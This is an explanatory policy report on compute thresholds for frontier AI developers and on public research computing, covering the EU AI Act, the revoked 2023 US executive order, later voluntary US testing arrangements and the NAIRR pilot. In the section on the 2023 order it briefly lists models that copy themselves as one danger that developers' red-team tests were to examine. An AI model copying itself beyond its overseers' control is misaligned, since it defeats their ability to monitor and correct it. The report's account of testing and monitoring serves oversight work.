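# Public research computing and compute rules for frontier AI developers

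## Two ways governments use computing power in AI policy

Developers train modern AI models by repeatedly running text, images or other data through a neural network, measuring how far the output falls from the target, and slightly adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters). Specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do this arithmetic, and for the largest models a data centre links thousands of them together. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure the amount used to train a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

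Governments use compute in AI policy in two different ways. Some attach legal duties to a model, or to the company that developed it, once training passes a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set it at 10^26, and California and New York later wrote the higher figure into state law. The duty is often a reporting rule, which requires the developer to tell a government or the public about a model, its tests, its risks or its accidents.

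The other way is to provide computing power to researchers. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU pay for supercomputers or cloud credit and let researchers use them free or at low cost. This is called public research compute, and its main purpose is to let universities and small groups run experiments that only large companies could otherwise afford.

Both policies are relevant to safety research, meaning work on evaluating, understanding, aligning or securing AI systems. Reporting rules might give outside researchers facts about the most capable models, and public computing resources might give them the computing power to study those models. How far either happens and whether one policy makes the other work better are separate questions.

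### Why compute attracts policy

The fullest statement of the case is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and several universities. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute comes from physical objects. The paper names four properties of compute that follow from this or go along with it.

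A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a seller or a state can refuse to supply them, whereas nobody can take back a leaked algorithm. Compute is quantifiable because one can count chips, hours and operations per second. The supply chain is also very concentrated. When the paper appeared, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made most of the advanced chips that outside customers ordered, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines on which TSMC depended.

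These properties let compute serve three functions, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Allocation is the ability to steer the technology by changing which people and projects have compute. (Computing centres also use "allocation" to mean a single award of machine time.) Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule.

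Reporting rules mainly serve visibility and are classified that way in the paper. Before the 2023 order, the US government usually learned of a new frontier model when everybody else did. A threshold also contributes modestly to enforcement, because it determines whom a law binds and a regulator can only punish a breach it knows about. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) said it would enforce the duties on general-purpose models with fines from 2 August 2026. The enforcement ideas in the 2024 paper go much further than these ordinary penalties. They include chips with built-in limits on how many can work together, remote lockouts, and training runs that need the consent of several parties.

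Providing public research compute is a form of allocation. The paper describes government-owned supercomputers and the awarding of time on them as perhaps the "paradigmatic" examples. The functions overlap. A government could use allocation to enforce rules by withdrawing machine time from a user who broke them, and it could use information from reports to check whether an allocation policy is reaching its goal.

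### What each tool does

| | Threshold or reporting rule | Public research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who is touched | The few developers whose training runs pass the line | Researchers, and in some schemes companies, who apply and win time |
| Compels or provides | Compels: notify, test, report incidents, secure the model | Provides: GPU-hours or cloud credit, sometimes with conditions |
| Cost to the state | Staff to read and check reports, and secure storage for them; developers pay for the rest | Chips, buildings, electricity and support staff, or the bill for cloud credit |
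| Product | Information, and a list of models that merit a closer look | Experiments, papers, software and people with experience |
| How it fails | A badly placed line, false or missing reports, leaks | Time for the wrong projects, too few people able to use it |

A compute threshold costs the government little to write, and most of its expense falls on companies that have already spent millions on a training run. It becomes expensive for the government if officials want to verify what the companies report. Public compute costs the government money from the start. The United Kingdom's 2026 *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, the country's main public machine for AI research, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Academic winners receive machine time but no cash. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) assumed a rental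 price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip, which they considered optimistic. At that price, the full 8 million GPU-hours would cost about $14 million.

Governments can also buy researchers credits for commercial cloud computing. Sastry and colleagues observe that credits are quicker to arrange, since no new institution has to run them, but that they strengthen the few companies that already dominate the cloud market. The paper also mentions the more basic objection that many economists think cash is better than goods for redistribution. A research group given cash could spend it on salaries, data or computing time.

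Sastry and colleagues describe allocation as a "blunt tool" because it depends on good information beforehand about which projects will be beneficial. A committee that awards GPU-hours has to judge projects by their proposals, which can only promise results. Compute also needs people who can use it, and if nobody supervises the work, a subsidy can pay for risky research as easily as for careful research. Reporting rules create a security risk, because a government office that holds many facts about frontier training runs is an excellent target for spies.

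### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Thresholds are in FLOP and awards are in GPU-hours, so comparing the two tools requires a conversion. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains an official one and gives developers two ways to estimate their training compute.

The first works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

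Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would need almost 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. The formula is an approximation for large "dense" transformer models, which use every parameter to process every token.

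The second way works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and U the utilisation, or the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. U is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The annex applies the formula to a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, the total is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. FLOP/s, a speed, is easily confused with FLOP, a total. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

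Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The GPU in a GH200 is from the same generation as the H100, so this calculation uses the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. If utilisation is 40%, a somewhat more cautious assumption than the annex's, one GPU-hour yields 0.989 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

| | GPU-hours | FLOP | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest award in the 2026 call | 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 | 9 hours |
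| Largest award in the 2026 call | 1.4 million | 2 × 10^24 | 11 days |
| EU threshold | 7 million | 10^25 | 54 days |
| The whole 2026 call | 8 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | 61 days |
| The US order and the state laws | 70 million | 10^26 | about 18 months |

The largest award comes to a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of the American one. If the organisers had given every hour of the call to a single project, that project would only just have crossed 10^25. The times assume that one job uses the entire machine without a breakdown, but no public centre would give one job the whole machine, and all large machines have breakdowns. At 50% utilisation the machine would reach 10^25 in 43 days, and at 30% in 72. Training with less precise numbers would shorten these times, because the same chips process such numbers faster and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision.

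The estimate of a model's cost is similarly imprecise. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, counting only the final run and excluding staff. At 40% utilisation, their hourly price implies a cost closer to $13 million for the smaller run. Either figure is far more than a normal university grant.

Which compute a developer must count matters as much as the formula. The European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. A year earlier, Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, the long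 first phase of training on bulk data. This is simpler because developers refine a finished model many times, and a new count for each version would create too much paperwork.

### A filter for models that need a closer look

Legislators set compute thresholds because they are worried about harm, but FLOP do not measure harm. Heim and Koessler fully accept this and still defend thresholds. They argue that more training compute lowers a model's loss, or its error in predicting data, and that models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them, so their failures have more serious consequences.

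Compute is only loosely related to capability. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and performance on others has seemed to jump suddenly. Capability is even more loosely related to risk, which also depends on who wants to misuse AI, whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society copes with an emergency. The paper concludes that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

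A regulator can know a model's training compute before the model exists, because a company about to spend millions on a training run has already worked out how much compute it will take. Tests of a model's abilities measure danger much more directly, but they can't be run until the model is trained, and users can't be counted until it is on the market. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to act as an "initial filter" that sets aside the great majority of models and marks a few for notification and testing. The test results would then decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to study their risks, although reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous. The AI Act is mostly consistent with this idea, because a developer whose model's training compute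 exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

A compute threshold that is too low burdens developers of harmless models and swamps the regulator, while one that is too high misses models that deserve attention. The right threshold also changes over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which is a reason to raise it. The falling price of compute is another reason to raise it. The number of FLOP that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, and each doubling brings smaller organisations within reach of a fixed threshold.

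### The case against fixed thresholds

Critics since then have mostly pointed to changes in how developers make models capable. One is distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that distillation separates a model's abilities from the training run that produced them. The EU's rules require a developer to count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the parent model. A distilled model can therefore inherit much of a frontier model's ability and remain far below the 10^25 threshold.

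A second change concerns inference, the use of a model after training. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and using more compute at that stage improves their answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that they all attach duties to training compute and none attaches them to inference compute. It suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. The figure is hypothetical, but the largest award on Isambard-AI would provide enough compute for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

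Algorithms are also steadily improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, training that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years, and at the fast end in about seven months. The paper infers that a threshold meant to catch catastrophically dangerous models has to come down over time, and that governing by compute would probably be impossible if progress continued until one consumer GPU could train such a model.

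Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU rule and the former US order both depended on figures reported by developers. Neither included an independent technical way to check whether a figure was right or whether a company had left out a training run. Ansari makes the same criticism of the UK, which relies on voluntary cooperation.

The main reply comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They accept much of the criticism, agreeing that reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and frequent updates have all weakened the link between pre-training compute and ability. They maintain that compute is still the best measure available before a model's release, but they give it a narrower role. They argue that a threshold should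 pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model above some fixed level of ability, and that officials should review it regularly.

This explains why experts disagree even about whether thresholds should rise or fall. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, according to Ansari, while *The Closing Window* expects thresholds to fall. A regulator has to raise the threshold as training runs grow if the goal is to watch the leading developers, but lower it as algorithms improve if the goal is to catch every model able to cause a given disaster. No single number can do both, and laws with a fixed threshold rarely state which purpose the threshold serves.

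The narrower purpose makes the objection about better algorithms much weaker. If a new technique helps every developer, their ranking by compute need not change much. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that refinements after training improve all models without letting small ones overtake several generations of large ones. Distillation is a harder objection to answer, because a distilled model could belong among the leading 20 and never appear on the list. The AI Act also lets the Commission classify such models by other criteria, such as number of users, but the Commission must make a separate decision about each one.

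To check developers' self-reports, Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare the design-based and hardware-based estimates, protect whistleblowers and monitor large clusters. Ansari judges that cloud companies' billing records could support checks today, although they do not cover machines a developer owns. Lennart Heim wrote or co-wrote all three works that make the case for compute in this debate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

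### How the two tools might support each other

Although governments could run either policy without the other, there are three claims about why they would work better together.

Heim and Koessler emphasise that training compute rises with cost, so a high threshold automatically exempts academics and start-ups. Sastry and colleagues also list excluding small-scale computing among their guardrails. The figures for Isambard-AI support this for general models at present, but not for specialised ones. The 2023 US order set a second, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. At 40% utilisation that is 70,000 GPU-hours, barely more than the smallest award in the UK's 2026 call, which has engineering biology as a priority field. The US order never bound British researchers, but a similar rule in Britain would have applied to training on a public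 machine.

Another claim is that disclosure tells outsiders what to study. An account of a developer's tests can show researchers which dangers the company examined, how it examined them, and what it left out, but only if the account is public. Reports under the 2023 order went to the government. The risk of espionage is a real reason for a government to keep such reports closed, but doing so also keeps them from people who might use them for research.

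Lastly, public machines might let outsiders check what developers say about their own models. Sastry and colleagues list less verification of companies' claims as a likely effect of the gap in compute between industry and universities. Such checks also require access to the models, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from the provision of compute, though it places both under "access". GPU-hours may be enough to test an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but testing a closed model also requires the developer's cooperation. A public machine also only helps if safety projects get time on it. The *AI open access call*, one of several routes to the UK's machines, lists six priority fields, from fusion energy to medical research, and AI safety is not one of them. The best evidence that public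 machines make these checks possible would be a published test of a frontier developer's statement, run on public GPU-hours by people who could not have paid for them.

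## The 2023 US executive order and its reporting rule

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The 36-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects ranging from bias in housing to the screening of synthetic DNA. Section 4.2 required developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the government. Another part instructed the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time.

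### What developers had to report

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can't oblige a private company to act unless a statute already gives the president that power, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets a president prepare American industry to supply the national defence, and one section lets the president demand reports, records and sworn testimony for that purpose. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to put the reporting duty in place. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already surveyed industries important to defence, took on the work.

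The duty on models applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. These companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour, and explain what they had done about the problems found.

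The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and models that copy themselves. Section 4.2 set no standard that models had to meet and did not let Commerce stop a release.

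Cluster owners had to report only the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules, under a separate emergency-powers law, requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

Commerce could set its own thresholds and revise them. The order set interim figures, and BIS changed some of them in the rule it proposed a year later.

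| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters: peak speed for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, without sparsity (a shortcut that raises a chip's advertised speed) |
| Clusters: connections | Over 100 gigabits per second, within one data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |
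| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not escape the threshold by training with whole numbers.

### The rule Commerce proposed

BIS first sent out a single compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Under the rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, a company planning a training run or a cluster above the thresholds within the next six months would have had to notify BIS by email each quarter. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, with a further 14 days to supply missing information or seven to clarify its answers. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

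Because the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, concerns the supply of goods and services for defence, BIS presented the reports in its Federal Register notice mainly as a study of suppliers. It argued that makers of military equipment were likely to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could produce them and whether the models were reliable and secure. BIS said one use of the information would be to decide whether to stimulate the development of more such models. The notice also covered dangerous capabilities, because hostile states or groups might use them. It doesn't mention supplying information to safety researchers.

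BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that their paperwork would take a combined 5,000 hours a year. That is about two and a half full-time jobs, or 330 hours per company if there were 15. BIS also judged that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the January 2024 survey must have dealt largely with plans and clusters rather than finished models.

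In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds.

### Could the cluster threshold have reached a public supercomputer?

The order's duty to report large computing clusters covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", and the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a definition of "company" that could include academic institutions and research centres. A university that ran a big enough machine would have had to report it. It is less clear whether machines that a federal agency owned outright would have been covered, since the proposed rule applied to entities "organized under the laws of the United States" and did not mention agencies.

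Size was the main obstacle to a public machine reaching the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster needs about 101,000 H100 chips to reach that peak. Britain's Isambard-AI has a peak of about 5.4 × 10^18, or 5% of the threshold. These figures assume 16-bit numbers, but the order did not specify a numerical precision, and the chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. At 8-bit precision, a cluster needs about 51,000 chips, and Isambard-AI reaches 11% of the threshold. An American public machine would therefore have had to be between nine and 19 times as large as Isambard-AI. Faster chips reduce the number required, so a fixed threshold would have become easier for public machines to reach each year.

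The cluster threshold makes sense as an early warning for the model threshold. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. By asking about clusters, the government could learn who was able to cross the model threshold within about a month.

Universities were much closer to the threshold for biological models, since reaching it would have taken about $126,000 of chip time at Heim and Koessler's price. A team might have had to report its work even though the public machine it used was far too small to be reportable itself. It is unclear how often this would have happened, because BIS put biological models into a separate survey and most of the order's duties applied to models with tens of billions of parameters.

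### What the government learned, and who else did

BIS said in September 2024 that it had collected information through the January survey, and it planned not to require companies that had already given complete answers to repeat them. That is the only firm public evidence that any reporting took place. No public record shows how many companies answered, what they wrote, or whether anyone outside the government read it.

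Outsiders were unlikely to see developers' answers, because the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

The contents of confidential reports can help safety research almost exclusively through government staff. An official who read the reports could have chosen better subjects for government tests or noticed a danger that several companies had found separately, but an academic could have used them only if an official passed on the lesson in a form the Act allowed. There is no public evidence that this happened.

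A duty to report can also have effects that don't depend on anyone reading the reports. A company that knows the government will ask for its test results has a reason to run better tests. NIST's guidance on red-teaming could help researchers who had never seen a company's answers. The Act's confidentiality rule restricted the government, and companies could still publish the same results. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and the duty lasted less than 15 months. The safest conclusion is that the reports gave outside researchers no known direct benefit.

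### Why one half ended and the other survived

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later he signed another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directing three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. Commerce had not finalized its reporting rule. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still classed it as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The research resource that the 2023 order started continued after the revocation.

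The best-documented explanation is that the new administration disliked placing duties on companies. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and took credit for removing his predecessor's constraints on developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier complained of regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. He was talking about the US AI Safety Institute, but the remark also fits a reporting duty based on a defence statute. The administration probably objected to compulsion itself, or to what might follow it, since the hours of paperwork were trivial for companies of this size. That objection didn't apply to a public research resource,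 which compels nobody.

The other explanations are inferences. A computing service has users who will complain if it closes, while the reports had no readers outside the government. Confidentiality may have protected the companies' secrets but left the reporting requirement without defenders. Money may have mattered too. Closing a pilot after agencies and companies have committed machines and staff wastes what they have spent, whereas ending a survey saves both a little work.

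The legal form of the two halves also mattered. The reporting duty depended on a continuing instruction to Commerce, which revocation removed. The pilot was already running by January 2025, and the agency running it did not need the order to continue. But revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could probably order a similar survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant powers in force.

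### What the federal government requires now

As of early December 2026, no federal reporting requirement applies specifically to frontier developers. The government gets information from them through voluntary arrangements, none of which uses a compute threshold.

The oldest is testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so staff can examine a model's capabilities directly. In that respect, CAISI gets more than the 2023 order provided for BIS, which was to receive only the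 companies' own accounts. But a company can withdraw, and Tom's Hardware pointed out in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing.

Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyberattack and defence abilities, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Unlike training compute, a benchmark score can't be determined until there is a model to test.

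The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The rules under the 2023 order, by contrast, were public, although the reports were secret.

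On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor is to examine the controls, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee all of this.

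Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies choose their own auditors because the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. The auditors report to the board committee, and neither the government nor the public has a right to see their findings.

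| | Is it compulsory? | What brings a model in | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order (revoked) | Yes | Training compute or cluster speed | Commerce Department |
| CAISI agreements | No | The developer's agreement | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies |
| June 2026 order | No | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Federal agencies |
| September 2026 accord | No | No numerical threshold | The company's board, from its own staff and an outside auditor |

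Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027. Commerce issued an interim rule on computing power in November 2026, but it concerned export controls and Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

Compulsory reporting may return through Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its requirements include model documentation, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For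 AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author, has been rewriting the bill to widen incident reporting and to cover AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, is closer to the 2023 order in what it would require of developers. They would have to give the National Security Agency information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, as well as the model itself for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, though according to MeriTalk they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would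 let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these proposals was law by early December. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, want binding rules, while Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majorities that override a veto.

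## The US National AI Research Resource

The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started in January 2024 under Biden's 2023 order and has outlasted the order by nearly two years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, leads it. Through NAIRR, researchers and teachers can apply for free use of supercomputers, cloud platforms, datasets and AI models belonging to federal centres, universities and companies.

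### From a task force to a pilot

According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024), the institute's directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, began organising universities and technology companies to support a national AI research resource in 2020 and called for a government task force. Congress created one through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In January 2023 the task force proposed a resource costing $2.6 billion over six years.

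Congress didn't provide that money, and the pilot that NSF opened a year later was much cheaper. It relied on machines that federal agencies already paid for and on in-kind donations from companies. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that the pilot had four parts: NAIRR Open for open research, NAIRR Secure for work on private data, NAIRR Software for making systems work together, and NAIRR Classroom for teaching. The Energy Department's contribution included a secure system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for analysing veterans' health records, according to insideHPC's *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024).

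The pilot grew quickly, from over 400 research teams and educators after 18 months (NSF, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2025) to about 900 after two and a half years (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026). More than half of the 900 probably joined in the year between those two counts.

NSF gave a different total in September 2026, "over 800 research projects". The two figures seem to count different things, since an educator may use a donated cloud platform to teach a course without having a research project. The 900 teams and educators could therefore easily include about 800 projects. Neither organisation has explained the difference, but NSF's figure is better for measuring research alone.

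### How a researcher gets machine time

In its first call, in early 2024, the NAIRR Pilot limited requests to three pages. Applicants had to explain their goal and timetable, estimate the computing and storage they needed, and describe their team's experience and any help it would want from staff. They also had to name a first and second choice of machine. Some of the machines are in restricted federal facilities, so applicants had to list the citizenship of everyone who would need an account.

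The call was generally open to researchers and educators based in the United States, though each machine had its own rules. Reviewers judged requests on six points:

- fit with the theme of the call
- readiness, and the chance of progress in the near term
- feasibility of the method
- need for these particular resources
- the team's experience with advanced computing
- the amount of computing and data required

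The criteria about readiness and experience favour people who have already used a supercomputer, which sits awkwardly with the aim of widening access.

Winners had six months to finish their projects. They had to submit two short progress updates and a three-page final report, and the pilot posted their names and abstracts on its website. All results had to be "open and publishable", and anyone who expected to produce commercial intellectual property had to deal directly with a computing centre instead.

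NAIRR's rules make it hard for researchers to withhold results, whereas the reporting rule in the same executive order kept developers' answers confidential. Openness suits most safety research, but a team measuring how much a model helps with making a pathogen, for example, might have good reasons to withhold some of its results.

Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells grant-writing software, describes the rules as of September 2026. Teams still write a three-page request, but they can now apply every month. Requests that arrive by the 15th get a decision by the end of the following month. Start-up awards last about three months and are for testing code and feasibility, while research awards last about twelve months. Nonprofits, government agencies, small companies with federal grants, and graduate students with a supervisor's letter can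 apply. Teams that receive an award must still publish their results.

### Machines, gifts and total capacity

The first projects all ran on federally funded machines. Those funded by NSF included Delta at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, Frontera and Lonestar in Texas, and Neocortex in Pittsburgh. The Energy Department provided Summit at Oak Ridge and the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, a collection of unusual AI chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq. NCSA reported that most of the projects on NSF-funded machines received time on Delta.

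NSF then paid for more chips. It gave NCSA another $9.8 million for Delta and its sister machine DeltaAI, partly for nodes that can hold models needing over a terabyte of GPU memory, according to insideHPC's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8M to NCSA for Delta, DeltaAI HPC* (2024). It also gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $5.3 million to add 34 servers with four H100 chips each to its Expanse machine, according to Bruch's *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities* (2024).

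Running continuously, those 136 chips could supply almost 1.2 million GPU-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a year, so they would take about six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about sixty to reach the American one.

Companies' resources became available in the second round, which opened on 6 May 2024. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the contributors. They offer cloud platforms, access to models, software and help with training. Nvidia pledged technology worth $30 million over two years, according to ExecutiveGov. That is about twice what NSF spent on the Delta and Expanse upgrades together, although cloud time valued by its donor is hard to compare with cash.

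Individual awards were small. Furong Huang's group at the University of Maryland received 20,000 GPU-hours on Delta, according to UMIACS's *Furong Huang Part of New Federal Initiative to Advance AI*. A group at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, received 50,000. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed for an H100, the awards would be worth $36,000 and $90,000. The NYU award equals the smallest in the UK's 2026 call, so even on H100s it would provide less than 1% of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold.

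A few users may now get far more computing power through a "Deep Partnership" track, which Granted describes as putting selected teams on thousands of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 2,000 of these chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two months. An academic project could therefore cross the threshold on a public machine if its award lasted long enough, but Granted doesn't give the length of these awards.

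The resource's total capacity is uncertain. Granted gives a figure of about 3.77 exaflop/s, which it attributes to NSF, but doesn't state the numerical precision or when the capacity was measured. If the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals the capacity of about 3,800 H100s, or 70% of Isambard-AI. If it refers to the 64-bit numbers that physicists and climate scientists use, matching it would take around 15 times as many H100s, which is implausible for these machines.

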